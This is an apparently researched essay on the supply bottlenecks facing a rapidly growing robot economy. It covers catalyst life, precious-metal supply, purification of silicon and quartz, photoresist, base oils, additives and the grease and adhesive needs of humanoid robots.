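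Coke can build up slowly or very fast. If a plant that makes hydrogen from natural gas feeds in too little steam, carbon filaments can plug the catalyst and crush its pellets within hours. Sintering is usually slower. It makes the metal particles grow, and the surface area of a gram of metal is inversely proportional to their diameter. A gram of platinum has 140 square metres of surface in particles 2 nanometres wide but only 28 in particles 10 nanometres wide, so growth from 2 to 10 nanometres removes four-fifths of the surface even though no platinum is lost.

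Regeneration removes coke well but repairs little other damage. In cracking catalyst, the steam that forms as the coke burns destroys part of the zeolite. *Catalytic Pyrolysis of Post-Consumer Polypropylene over a Regenerated FCC Catalyst* reports that a regenerated powder had 85% of the surface area of fresh catalyst but only 46% of its pore volume. The fresh figures come from a different catalyst, so the comparison is rough. For some platinum catalysts, refiners can use chlorine and oxygen to spread merged metal particles out again. Ammonia plant operators can recover much of their catalyst's activity after a water leak by carefully repeating the activation, but they cannot reuse old catalyst after unloading it.

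Engineers choose the reactor to suit the life of the catalyst, as Baerns (2011) explains in *Catalyst Deactivation*. If the catalyst lasts for years, they leave it in a fixed bed until they replace it. If it lasts for months, they stop the reactor to regenerate it. If it lasts for weeks, they can build several reactors and run them in turn. A catalyst that fails in seconds has to circulate, as in cracking. A short catalyst life therefore makes a plant more complicated but does not prevent large-scale production.

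### Producers and the first fill

A few companies dominate ammonia catalyst production. The Danish company Topsoe states in *Ammonia synthesis catalysts* that plants using its catalysts make over half of the world's ammonia. Johnson Matthey supplies the largest plants, which make over 3,600 tonnes a day, according to its page *The world's largest plants*. Clariant is another important producer. Cracking catalyst has more makers, including W. R. Grace, BASF, Albemarle and the Chinese state companies Sinopec and CNPC, according to the market survey *Global FCC Refinery Catalysts Market by Size, by Type, by Application*.

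Makers of long-lived catalysts are used to selling replacements, which is a problem if the economy suddenly starts to grow fast. Suppose the ammonia industry has stopped growing and each load of catalyst lasts ten years. Catalyst makers then sell a tenth of the installed amount each year. If ammonia capacity doubles in the next year, the new plants need as much catalyst as all the old ones contain, and sales rise elevenfold. If capacity keeps doubling every year, sales only have to double each year after that.

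Cracking would need no such jump. If a unit uses up its whole load of catalyst every two months, the makers already sell six loads a year for each unit. Filling a second unit for the first time takes one more load, adding 17% to those annual sales.

Owners of old ammonia plants could postpone replacing their catalyst, but in this example that would free only enough for 10% growth. Catalyst makers would have to build furnaces and crushers a year or two ahead of the new plants. That should be affordable, because the plants need only about 340 grams of catalyst for each tonne of yearly ammonia capacity, and the main ingredient is iron ore. Some refinery-catalyst factories may have spare capacity, because S&P Global's *Catalysts, Petroleum and Chemical Process* (2025) reports slow growth or falling output in certain regions.

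### The supply of precious metals

Platinum, palladium, rhodium, iridium, ruthenium and osmium occur together in the same ores. Sales of platinum and palladium pay for most of the mining, while iridium and rhodium are by-products.

| Metal | Mined in 2025 (tonnes) | Recycled supply | Important uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | about 170 | 57 tonnes expected in 2026 | Car exhausts, jewellery, chemicals, glass |
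| Rhodium | about 22 | Mainly from scrapped cars | Car exhausts (about 85%), chemicals, glass |
| Iridium | about 7 | Almost none on the open market | Electrodes, crucibles, spark plugs, chemicals |

The platinum output figure is from Schulte's *Platinum-Group Metals* (US Geological Survey, 2026), and the recycling forecast is from SMM's *WPIC* (2026). *PGM Fact Sheet Iridium* (International Platinum Group Metals Association, 2026) shows that iridium output barely changed between 2019 and 2025. About 80% of it comes from South Africa. Almost half of new iridium goes into electrodes, including those that factories use to make copper foil for batteries and circuit boards, both of which robots need.

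High prices have not yet brought more mining. In 2026 platinum cost 110% more than a year earlier and rhodium 83% more, according to *Platinum, rhodium to outperform palladium in 2026, Metals Focus forecasts* (2026). But Johnson Matthey (2026) expected South African and Russian mines to ship less platinum that year, and demand for platinum, ruthenium and iridium to exceed supply. A year is little time for mining to respond. Reopening or extending a shallow mine takes 8 to 18 months, opening a new shallow mine takes 3 to 4 years, and opening a deep one takes 6 to 8. Refining can then take up to six months, according to the International Platinum Group Metals Association's *PGM Fact Sheet Rhodium* (2026).

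Recycling helps a steady industry much more than a growing one. Chemical companies usually keep ownership of the metal in their catalysts and have refiners return it in a fresh load. But if a catalyst lasts five years and new installations double every year, the metal coming back this year was installed when new installations were one thirty-second of their present level. Even perfect recycling would supply about 3% of what the new plants need.

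### How many doublings the metals allow

Users can also put less metal into each product. Proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysis cells, which make hydrogen, have typically carried 1 to 2 milligrams of iridium per square centimetre. Laboratory cells have worked with 0.2 milligrams or less, though seldom for as long as a commercial cell has to last. Glassmakers' hot equipment is made of an alloy with 5% to 20% rhodium, depending on the price, but using less rhodium means using more platinum. Total rhodium demand fell from 37 tonnes in 2019 to 33 tonnes in 2025, partly because high prices led users to economize.

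An improvement by a factor of N allows log₂(N) doublings. The next table gives the number of doublings for iridium electrodes if mine output stays flat. These electrodes use about 3 of the 7 tonnes of iridium mined each year.

| Change | Increase in electrode output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| All new iridium goes into electrodes | 2.3 times | 1.2 |
| Each electrode needs a tenth as much | 10 times | 3.3 |
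| Both | 23 times | 4.5 |

Even in the last case, iridium supply would meet demand for only four and a half years if demand doubled every year. That case is also optimistic, because it requires other users to give up iridium entirely. But hydrogen can be made without iridium. Older alkaline electrolysers use nickel electrodes, and most hydrogen today comes from natural gas.

Industrial uses of rhodium have more room to grow because most of the metal now goes into car exhaust systems. Chemical plants and glassmakers need only about 4.3 tonnes a year. If electric cars replaced petrol cars, the 22 tonnes mined each year would cover 2.4 doublings of these other uses, and scrapped cars would supply more for a while. But car exhausts now take about 60% of all platinum-group metals. If that market disappeared before other demand grew, mines might close, and rhodium and iridium output would fall.

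Chemists can sometimes avoid using a precious metal. According to Sneed, an iron catalyst with added cobalt has replaced ruthenium in ammonia production. But major acetic acid plants switched from rhodium to iridium, which is even scarcer. A new metal can change a plant's by-products and water balance, so even a catalyst found by AI would need long tests before owners adopted it.

If users could not use platinum-group metals more sparingly, doubling output every year would soon exhaust known reserves. Mines now produce about 420 tonnes a year, and Schulte puts reserves at more than 76,000 tonnes. Those reserves would last about 180 years at the present rate, but only seven and a half if output doubled every year. Finding as much ore again would add only one year.

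## Making materials pure enough

A few parts per billion of hydrogen sulfide can disable a nickel catalyst, and many materials for chips have to be purer than that. With standard purification methods, each extra nine of purity (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) costs about as much as the one before. Producers have more trouble removing impurities that behave like the product, avoiding contamination by metal from their own pipes and containers, and measuring the impurities that remain.

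### Why a few atoms per billion matter

A cubic centimetre of silicon contains 5 × 10²² atoms. At room temperature only about 10¹⁰ electrons in that volume are free to carry current, so pure silicon barely conducts. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to control how well it conducts. A phosphorus atom has five outer electrons, one more than silicon, and the extra one can move through the crystal. A boron atom has three, which leaves a hole that can also carry current. One boron atom per billion silicon atoms adds 5 × 10¹³ holes per cubic centimetre and makes the silicon conduct about a thousand times better.

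If a chipmaker wants 20 boron atoms per billion and the silicon arrives with one per billion already in it, the wafer will be 5% off target, and the next delivery may be off by a different amount. For this reason, silicon producers count only dopants, not carbon, oxygen or metals, when they state purity as a number of nines, according to Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers*. Some advertise twelve nines, or one dopant atom per trillion, but the best measurements from Wacker, the largest maker of chip-grade silicon, show 9 per trillion, which is eleven nines. Germanium for radiation detectors has to be even purer. *Machine-Learning Optimization of Detector-Grade Yield in High-Purity Germanium Crystal Growth* (2026) puts the limit at about 10¹⁰ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, or one in four trillion.

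Metals such as iron and copper cause a different kind of damage by trapping moving charges. The wafer maker GW-Semi contaminated half a wafer with copper, heated it to 900 °C and let it cool. The copper collected near the surface, where chipmakers build transistors.

Metals often reach the wafer in the liquids used to clean and rinse it. A film of liquid 10 micrometres thick that contains one part per billion of iron leaves about 10 billion iron atoms on each square centimetre of wafer when it dries. Chipmakers commonly set their limit at about that level or lower. For chips with features smaller than 90 nanometres, suppliers of process chemicals have to detect impurities below one part per trillion, according to *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that chipmaking now uses over 85% of all non-radioactive elements. The purity required ranges from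 four or five nines (99.99% or 99.999%) for gold to eleven nines for silicon.

Extra purity costs money, so producers stop purifying when it no longer helps. PV Tech's *Silicon for solar applications* warns against over-purifying silicon for solar cells, since cell makers add dopants anyway and mainly need to keep out harmful metals.

### Distillation and crystallization

Distillation separates liquids that evaporate to different degrees. Inside a column, vapour rises through liquid that trickles down, and the two meet at a series of stages. The relative volatility, α, measures how much more readily one substance evaporates than the other. At an ideal stage, the amount of impurity relative to the product falls by a factor of α. The number of stages is therefore

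*N* = ln(*c*₁ / *c*₂) / ln α

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the impurity levels before and after. If α is 2, each tenfold cut takes about 3.3 stages. Going from 1% to one part per billion is a ten-million-fold cut, so it takes about 23.

| Relative volatility | Stages for each tenfold cut | Stages from 1% to one part per billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 23 |
| 1.2 | 12.6 | 88 |
| 1.05 | 47 | 330 |
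| 1 | No separation | No separation |

These are minimum figures for a column that yields no product. Working columns often need about twice as many stages. Separation also takes much more heat when the relative volatility is low. For each tonne of product, operators must boil, condense and return at least 1 tonne of liquid to the column if α is 2, but at least 20 tonnes if α is 1.05.

Crystallization purifies a material because most impurities fit badly into a growing crystal and stay in the liquid. If each round leaves a twentieth of the impurity in the crystals and recovers 80% of the product, five rounds cut the impurity by a factor of 3.2 million but leave only 33% of the product. Plants avoid most of this loss by returning the leftover liquid to an earlier round. Reaching higher purity then mainly requires more vessels and time rather than more raw material.

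### Zone refining

In zone refining, a heater melts a narrow band of a solid bar and moves slowly along it. The bar melts at the front of the band and freezes again behind it. Most impurities travel with the liquid to the far end, which workers cut off. How well this works depends on the distribution coefficient *k*, the concentration of an impurity in the newly frozen solid divided by its concentration in the liquid. William Pfann, who introduced the method in 1952, derived a formula for a single pass. Ananna, Armani and colleagues (2026), in *Application of zone refining to the development of NaI(Tl) detectors*, give it as

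*C*(*x*) = *C*₀ [1 − (1 − *k*) e^(−*kx*/*w*)]

Here *C*₀ is the original concentration, *x* is the distance from the start of the bar and *w* is the length of the molten band. If *k* is 0.1, the start of the bar keeps 10% of its impurity. The bar keeps 1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.1), or 19%, at one band-length from the start. The formula does not apply to the last band-length, where the impurity piles up.

Extra passes eventually stop helping, because each one remelts the dirty end and spreads some of its impurity back along the bar. Ananna and colleagues calculate that if *k* is 0.5 and the bar is five times as long as the molten band, passes after about the twentieth barely improve purity. By then, cutting off the dirtiest 40% leaves material with a tenth of the original impurity level. If the bar is twice as long, 24 passes give the same purity after cutting off only 20%.

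The heater also has to move slowly. Impurities build up in the liquid beside the freezing surface unless they have time to spread out, which raises the coefficient to

*k*ₑ = *k* / [*k* + (1 − *k*) e^(−*V*δ/*D*)]

where *V* is the heater's speed, δ is the thickness of the still layer of liquid at the surface, and *D* is the rate at which the impurity diffuses. If *k* is 0.1 and *V*δ/*D* is 1, the effective coefficient is 0.23. A heater moving at a tenth of that speed brings it down to 0.11, but every pass takes ten times as long. A factory can make up for this by refining many bars at once, or by melting several bands in the same bar.

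Suerfu, Calaprice and Souza tested the method on sodium iodide, a salt used in dark-matter detectors, that was already very pure (*Zone refining of ultra-high purity sodium iodide for low-background detectors*, 2021). They sealed 744 grams in a quartz tube and made 53 passes in about two weeks. Potassium fell from 7.5 parts per billion to less than 0.8 in the first part of the bar and rose to 460 at the far end. Caesium fell from 44 parts per billion to 0.3.

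Purifying a material need not waste much of it. A physics project refined germanium that was too valuable to lose, and 65% to 80% of each bar met the specification after the first round, according to *The Processing of Enriched Germanium for the MAJORANA DEMONSTRATOR* (2017). The team kept refining the impure ends until 98.3% of the new germanium passed.

### Ion exchange

Ion exchange removes dissolved metals from water and other process liquids. The liquid flows through a bed of plastic beads that carry loosely held hydrogen ions. Metal ions replace the hydrogen ions and stay on the beads.

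A litre of beads can hold about 40 grams of sodium. That is enough to remove the sodium from 40 tonnes of water containing one part per million, or 40,000 tonnes containing one part per billion. Removing the last traces therefore uses up very few beads, although plants usually replace them before they are full because old beads start to shed material into the water. Impurities without an electric charge can pass through the beads. Boron in water is mostly uncharged boric acid, and it is often the first element to leak through an ageing bed.

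### What separation leaves behind

Some impurities are too similar to the product to separate easily. Trichlorosilane, the liquid from which producers make pure silicon, boils at 31.8 °C. Its impurity methyldichlorosilane, a carbon compound, boils at about 41 °C, so removing it takes more than twice as many stages as removing a compound with a relative volatility of 2. In the sodium iodide experiment, the level of lead was about the same at both ends of the bar, so more passes would not have helped. In such cases engineers may pass the liquid over a solid that binds the impurity, or turn the impurity into a compound that is easier to remove.

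Pipes and containers can add impurities faster than another column removes them. Suppose a plant sends one tonne of a chemical a day through 100 metres of pipe with a 25 mm bore. The pipe has 7.9 square metres of inner wall. If each square metre sheds one microgram of metal a day, the chemical picks up 8 parts per trillion of metal after leaving the last column. To limit contamination from the container, Suerfu and colleagues washed their quartz tube with two acids and pure water, baked it under vacuum at 400 °C, and spent a week drying the powder.

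New pipes and vessels shed the most impurities, so operators of a new high-purity plant may have to flush it for weeks before the product passes purity tests. A company that copies its own plant at least knows which linings, valves and seals to buy. People also shed salt and dust, which is one reason robots may do this work better.

Measuring purity can take longer than purifying the material. A mass spectrometer, a common instrument for measuring trace metals, could not detect rubidium in the sodium iodide below 200 parts per trillion. But zone refining had pushed the rubidium to the end of the bar, where it reached a measurable 700 parts per trillion. From this, Suerfu and colleagues calculated that the original powder had contained 5 to 14 parts per trillion. Radioactive lead is far harder to detect, because Ananna and colleagues are concerned about a few parts in 10¹⁹. Measuring that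 directly means counting decays underground for at least several months.

Chipmakers need far less sensitivity than that, but they have a similar problem. If a supplier's instruments can't detect a harmful impurity, the first sign may be a drop in the number of working chips weeks after delivery.

### From quartz to polysilicon

The polysilicon process outlined earlier turns a solid into a liquid so that distillation can purify it, and then turns it back into a solid.

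1. A furnace heats quartz with carbon and produces metallurgical silicon, which is 98% to 99% pure. This takes roughly 12 kWh of electricity per kilogram.
2. The silicon, ground to a powder, becomes trichlorosilane at about 300 °C: Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂.
3. Columns distil the trichlorosilane. Its main companion, silicon tetrachloride, boils 25 °C higher, which gives a relative volatility of a little over 2. Purification systems can now bring boron below 10 parts per trillion, according to TaiyangNews' *Energy And Scale Reshape Polysilicon Manufacturing*.
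4. The vapour flows with hydrogen over thin silicon rods that an electric current heats to about 1,100 °C. It breaks down, and pure silicon builds up on the rods.
5. Workers or machines break the rods into chunks. For chips, acid then removes a thin layer of the surface, along with the metals on it.

The fourth step wastes a lot of trichlorosilane. In one of the reactions, which Wacker gives as 4 SiHCl₃ → Si + 3 SiCl₄ + 2 H₂, only one silicon atom in four ends up on the rod. Plants recover the silicon tetrachloride and either turn it back into trichlorosilane or sell it for making silicones and silica.

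The table compares electricity use for the two grades. It comes from *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), which Wacker paid for.

| Step | Solar grade (kWh/kg) | Chip grade (kWh/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Making trichlorosilane | 9 | 9 |
| Distillation | 0 (3 cycles) | 0 (5 cycles) |
| Deposition | 35 | 66 |
| Acid etching | – | 1 |
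| Gas recovery, hydrogen and other services | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 92 |

Distillation needs no extra electricity because it runs on waste heat from the deposition reactors. The total for chip grade comes from a model. Estimates from company reports go up to 124 kWh, but they are less exact because the companies' plants make several products.

Deposition is also the slow step. The rods start 20 mm thick and finish at 150 to 180 mm. Solar-grade rods can grow by 1.9 mm an hour, and chip-grade rods by about 1 mm because their layers have to be more even. If those rates refer to the diameter, a solar-grade run takes around three days and a chip-grade run five to seven. This is consistent with AIChE's figure of 3 to 5 days for a run of up to 3,700 kg. More staff would not speed up deposition. Wacker's *Annual Report 2022* describes the deposition hall at one of its German plants as deserted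 apart from a single operator.

At AIChE's figure of 30 kg an hour, one reactor running 8,000 hours a year makes 240 tonnes. A plant making 100,000 tonnes a year would need more than 400 of these reactors, though newer ones are larger.

Brailovsky and colleagues list the impurity limits as atoms per cubic centimetre and as weight. Converting the dopant limits to parts per billion gives this comparison:

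| Impurity | Solar grade | Lowest chip grade | Highest chip grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus, arsenic and antimony | 5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Boron and aluminium | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Six common metals in the bulk (by weight) | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The chip grades contain 15 to 150 times less dopant than the solar grade and take about one and a half to two times as much electricity to make. This is strong evidence that once a process works, it can reach higher purity without a prohibitive increase in electricity use. The limit on metals, however, is stricter for the solar grade than for the lowest chip grade.

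Solar-grade production can still use less energy. The average for Chinese plants fell from 71 kWh per kilogram in 2018 to 54.5 in 2024, and by 2026 most of the leading producers' plants were using 48 to 50, according to InfoLink. China also legally limits total energy use. The limit for existing plants is the energy in 6.3 kg of standard coal per kilogram of silicon, according to pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026). The average in 2025 was 6.8 kg, according to OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. The limit is 4.6 kg for a different process, which grows silicon beads from silane gas.

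A robot economy that ran short of chip-grade silicon could convert some of the plants that make solar-grade silicon. A plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of solar grade a year would make about 50,000 tonnes of chip grade, because the chip-grade process is slower. That is about twice the estimated 24,500 tonnes of chip grade that Wacker and Hemlock, a large American producer, together made in 2024. The owner would have to add distillation capacity, line the reactors with silver and handle the product far more cleanly. Flushing metals out of the old pipes might be harder still, so building new chip-grade lines alongside could be quicker.

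### Photoresist

Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that chipmakers spread on wafers, has no single figure for purity because it is a mixture of a polymer, a solvent, an acid generator and small amounts of other additives. Light breaks up the acid generator, which releases acid. When chipmakers bake the wafer, the acid works as a catalyst, and one molecule can alter a hundred or more units of the polymer. A developing liquid then washes away the altered polymer and leaves the pattern.

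Because each acid molecule acts so many times, small errors have large effects. A few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can neutralize enough acid to deform the lines. If a batch has slightly too much acid generator, the lines come out at the wrong width on every wafer.

The producer makes the polymer in a batch vessel, usually over several hours. Every batch contains chains of many lengths, and short chains dissolve faster than long ones. Washing can remove leftover ingredients and the shortest chains, and ion exchange can remove metals, but no purification step makes all the remaining chains alike. The producer therefore has to get the same spread of lengths in every batch by controlling temperature, stirring and how fast ingredients are added. Technicians then weigh out the other ingredients and pump the mixture through filters with pores a few nanometres wide, often recirculating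 it for days. Finally, they coat test wafers, print patterns on them and measure the lines.

Filtering matters because a particle can ruin a chip even if the liquid is chemically pure. If 0.2 ml of photoresist stays on a wafer after coating, and each millilitre contains five harmful particles, each coating leaves an average of one particle on the wafer. Making a chip that needs 50 coatings would expose the wafer to an average of 50 particles.

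Producing more makes it easier to keep the product consistent. If batches of polymer differ at random by about 4%, blends of 16 batches will differ by about 1%, because random differences shrink with the square root of the number of batches. A producer that makes two batches a year cannot do this. But a new production line may make a slightly different polymer even with identical equipment, and customers will test the new polymer before they accept it. Matching the old product could easily take longer than building the line.

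### Why high-purity quartz is scarce

Wafer makers melt polysilicon at about 1,420 °C in a fused-quartz bowl called a crucible, then slowly pull a single-crystal ingot out of the melt. The hot silicon gradually dissolves the crucible. According to The Quartz Corp's *Silicon wafer production*, one crucible lasts about eight ingots over 400 hours, and a full ingot can weigh over 500 kg.

Suppose 1 kg of the crucible dissolves for each 500-kg ingot, and the quartz contains 16 parts per million of aluminium, a typical figure for the best natural sand. The molten silicon then picks up 32 parts per billion of aluminium, thousands of times more than the highest grade of polysilicon may contain. The aluminium concentration in the growing crystal is only about a five-hundredth of that in the melt, or about 0.06 parts per billion at first. But the crystal takes up most of the boron, so the crucible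 must contain hardly any. Lithium and sodium are also a problem because they soften the crucible.

Quartz is one of the most common minerals, but most of it is unsuitable because other atoms took the place of silicon when the crystal formed. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much these substitutions matter in *The Tibet leucogranite as a potential high-purity-quartz raw material*. They crushed granite from Tibet, separated the quartz with sieves and magnets, soaked it in hot acid, then roasted it in chlorine. The table gives their results for one of two samples, in parts per million, beside those for IOTA, a commercial sand the industry uses as its benchmark.

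| Element | Before | After acid | After acid and chlorine | IOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 74.7 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sodium | 19.4 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Aluminium | 60.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 16.2 |
| Lithium | 8.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Titanium | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

Acid removed 99% of the calcium, much of which was probably in tiny bubbles of fluid and grains of other minerals. The small rise in calcium after the chlorine step may be due to contamination or measurement error. The acid removed only 11% of the titanium, whose atoms replace silicon atoms in the crystal. The final product was 99.997% pure, but it had nearly five times as much titanium as the benchmark sand.

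The best quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Rock there melted deep underground with almost no water, which kept impurities low, and then cooled over about 100 million years, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*. The large crystals that formed contain unusually few foreign atoms. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, operate there and process the quartz further. Spruce Pine supplies more than 80% of the world's commercial high-purity quartz, according to Energy Connects' *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine*.

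Demand for high-purity quartz can quickly outrun supply. Chen, Thomas and Johnson's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* reports that solar demand rose from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, and that the average price rose from under $10 a kilogram to over $20. Prices fell in 2024, when Chinese solar companies had too much capacity. Hurricane Helene flooded the Spruce Pine area that year and cut off its roads and electricity, but customers had enough quartz in stock to keep operating. Chen and colleagues think good ore is scarcer than the capacity to process it.

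### New deposits and synthetic quartz

In April 2025 China announced deposits of more than 35 million tonnes of high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang (Goodin, 2026, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*). That is about 350 times what US producers sold that year, so quantity is not an obstacle. But early tests reached a purity of only 99.995% to 99.998%, which leaves 20 to 50 parts per million of impurity, while Spruce Pine quartz has less than 10 parts per million. *Analyzing trace element distribution and purification of vein quartz* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies further deposits in Inner Mongolia.

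Chinese quartz is already good enough for some uses in chipmaking. Jiangsu Pacific Quartz supplies tubes, plates and wafer holders to the equipment makers Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, and a Chinese memory-chip maker has approved its products (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing*, September 2026). These parts touch finished wafers rather than molten silicon. Spruce Pine is still the only large source of quartz for chip-grade crucibles, though Russia supplies a modest amount.

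Manufacturers can also make pure silica without a special ore. They distil silicon tetrachloride, which polysilicon plants produce anyway, and react it with water vapour or oxygen to form silica. Distillation removes the titanium and aluminium before they can be trapped in a crystal. Synthetic silica costs more, but a crucible needs it only on the inside. The patent *Manufacture of quartz glass crucible* (USPTO.report) describes one method, in which the maker melts natural quartz powder into a bowl, then feeds synthetic powder into the hot interior, where it fuses to the wall. Momentive Technologies' *Crucible Products* lists a crucible for growing chip-grade silicon with a synthetic inner surface, so this is an established product.

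Another option is cultured quartz, which factories grow as crystals in hot water under pressure. Goodin writes that it can replace natural high-purity quartz but rarely does, because of its price. In 2025 it cost about $200 a kilogram, compared with at most $12 for the natural material.

Chipmakers could afford that difference. Suppose an 80-kg crucible lasts for only one 400-kg ingot, which yields 1,600 wafers. Natural quartz at $12 a kilogram would cost 60 cents a wafer and cultured quartz $10, while a blank wafer of the largest standard size sells for around $100. Solar companies get more silicon from each crucible, but their margins are much smaller. If an 80-kg crucible lasted for eight 500-kg ingots, cultured quartz would still add about $4 a kilogram to the cost of silicon, and polysilicon has recently sold for only several dollars a kilogram.

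Spruce Pine could therefore slow an economy that grew without warning, but it wouldn't permanently limit the number of chips. Replacing it would mean building more plants for synthetic or cultured material and having wafer makers test the crucibles. One recent project suggests how long this could take. In September 2026 the Chinese supplier Grandit announced a plant for chip-grade quartz materials that will use a British firm's technology, according to Yicai Global's *China's Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan* (2026). The first phase will cost about $50 million, make 720 tonnes a year and open within 28 months. Demand that doubled every year would grow fivefold in those 28 months.

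## Lubricants and adhesives

Factories make most lubricants and adhesives by mixing ingredients, so extra capacity takes far less time to build than a synthetic quartz plant. But the ingredients come from refineries and chemical plants, and a robot maker may want months of tests before it trusts a new mixture.

### What a lubricant contains

Base oil makes up most of a lubricant. In a grease, it typically accounts for 75% to 90% of the weight. Another 5% to 20% is thickener, usually a soap, whose tiny fibres slowly release the oil to the gear teeth. The rest is additives, including:

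- Antiwear additives, which break down where metal rubs on metal and leave a thin film that wears away instead of the steel.
- Antioxidants, which interrupt the chain reaction that turns oil into acid and sludge. This uses them up, and the oil then ages quickly.
- Antifoam additives, often a few parts per million of silicone oil, which burst bubbles. Foam is mostly air, so a gear running in it gets too little oil.

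A grease that Mobil sells for robot gearboxes has a lithium thickener, a blend of mineral and synthetic oils, and additives that include a molybdenum compound.

To make a lithium grease, operators mix lithium hydroxide and a fatty acid from castor oil into base oil, where the two react to form soap. They heat the mixture to about 200 °C, cool it, stir in the additives and pass it through a mill. This takes about a day, whereas blending a liquid oil takes a few hours. A vessel that makes one 5-tonne batch a day can produce 1,500 tonnes in a 300-day year.

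### Base oils and the shortage of 2026

Making base oil takes much more equipment. Refiners treat a heavy part of crude oil with hydrogen at high pressure over several catalysts, which remove sulfur and reshape the molecules so that the oil flows when cold and stays thick enough when hot. The industry calls the most thoroughly refined mineral oils Group III. Polyalphaolefin (PAO), a synthetic base oil common in high-performance greases, comes from ethylene.

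In March 2026, Iranian attacks shut plants in Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that had about a fifth of the world's Group III capacity, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Iran Strikes Shut Down 20% of Global Group III Supply*. By September, some American retailers were rationing synthetic motor oil, according to *Synthetic motor oil shortage worsens* (Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann, 2026). Group III plants had been running at close to 70% of capacity in 2025, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Swamped*, so on paper the remaining plants could have made up the loss by running at about 88%.

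Base oil was scarce partly because Asian refineries were short of raw material, and partly because diesel had become so profitable that refiners gained little by making base oil instead. In April, making base oil rather than diesel brought in only $22.50 a tonne in extra profit, compared with a five-year average of $285, according to Argus. The shortage then spread as blenders looked for alternatives. By August thin grades of PAO were scarce too, according to *The Lubricant Supply Crisis* (2026), a report by the Society of Tribologists and Lubrication Engineers on a discussion held there.

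Repairs have been slow. Shell's Pearl plant in Qatar, the largest of the three, partly restarted in October after six months (Terminal's *Shell Partly Restores Pearl GTL Plant in Qatar After Six-Month Shutdown* (2026)). Argus had reported that one of Pearl's two production lines would need a year of repairs. ExxonMobil's new plant in Texas will not open until early 2028.

War caused this shortage, so it is weak evidence about what fast growth would do, but it does show that idle capacity can be unavailable when customers need it. Base-oil plants ran at 60% to 70% of capacity in 2025. If all of them could run at full capacity, the extra output would cover only six to nine months of growth in an economy that doubled every year.

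### Additive makers

Four companies, Lubrizol, Infineum, Afton and Chevron Oronite, have over 80% of the lubricant additive market, according to S&P Global Commodity Insights (2021). They make most of the ingredients themselves and sell them in ready-mixed packages. Trouble at one plant can therefore affect many brands of oil. When a flood closed Afton's plant in Sauget, Illinois, the company suspended its delivery commitments for just over a month, and the effects lasted longer, according to Lubes'n'Greases.

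Afton announced an additive plant in Singapore in July 2012, according to Digital Refining's *Afton Chemical to expand their Manufacturing Facility on Jurong Island* (2015), and opened it in May 2016, almost four years later. The first phase cost about $115 million, according to Fuels & Lubes' *Afton Chemical celebrates completion of Phase II expansion of Jurong additive plant*. That is about 5% of the $2.16 billion that Afton's parent company earned from lubricant additives in 2025 (Lubes'n'Greases, *Additive Market Trends*). The company could probably afford to build several such plants at once, but there hasn't been enough demand to justify it. In 2021 S&P expected the market to grow by less than 2% a year.

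### What a structural epoxy contains

The epoxy that holds a magnet to a rotor starts as two parts, a resin and a hardener. Each end of a typical resin molecule has a ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, which opens easily. Hydrogen atoms on the hardener, usually an amine, open the rings, and the molecules link up into a solid network. The mix needs about one of these hydrogens for each ring. A common resin has one ring for every 190 units of molecular weight, and the hardener diethylenetriamine has one such hydrogen for every 20.6, so 100 grams of resin needs 100 × 20.6 / 190, or about 11 grams of hardener. With much less, many rings stay closed and the glue is weak.

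Manufacturers add silica or alumina powder to thicken the glue and reduce shrinkage, and often rubber particles to stop cracks. Mixing it under vacuum to remove air takes a few hours. At room temperature, a two-part epoxy may need a day to harden and a week to reach full strength, but in an oven it needs only about an hour. A factory can cure thousands of rotors at once.

The ingredients of epoxy adhesives come from a chain of large continuous plants. One plant combines benzene and propylene into cumene, a second turns cumene into phenol and acetone, and a third combines those into bisphenol A. The resin maker reacts bisphenol A with epichlorohydrin, which producers make from propylene and chlorine or from glycerol. The same resin goes into paints, circuit boards and wind-turbine blades, so robot glue would be a very small share of demand.

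### Grease and adhesive for ten million robots

A humanoid with 30 joints would need roughly 600 grams of grease, assuming the same average per joint as a small industrial arm. An ABB manual page, *Type of grease in gearboxes*, lists 58, 40, 10, 3.5, 5 and 3.5 grams for the arm's six joints, or 120 grams in all, an average of 20 grams. If the humanoid worked day and night and needed new grease every fifteen weeks, as in the earlier example from Yamaha's manual, it would use another 2.1 kg a year. That annual figure is a high estimate because many gears go longer between changes.

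Gluing the magnets into a humanoid takes 16 grams of adhesive, if the magnets are 3 mm thick and the layer of glue under each one is 0.1 mm thick. This assumes 3 kilograms of magnets, which is within the range that Alden estimated and has a volume of 400 cubic centimetres. Coils, sensors, screws and body panels also need adhesive or sealant. The table's total of 200 grams for all these uses is a guess, but probably a generous one.

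| | Per robot | Ten million robots | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grease, first fill | 0.6 kg | 6,000 tonnes | 0.5% |
| Grease, replaced each year | 2.1 kg | 21,000 tonnes | 1.9% |
| Adhesive | 0.2 kg | 2,000 tonnes | Under 0.1% of epoxy resin |

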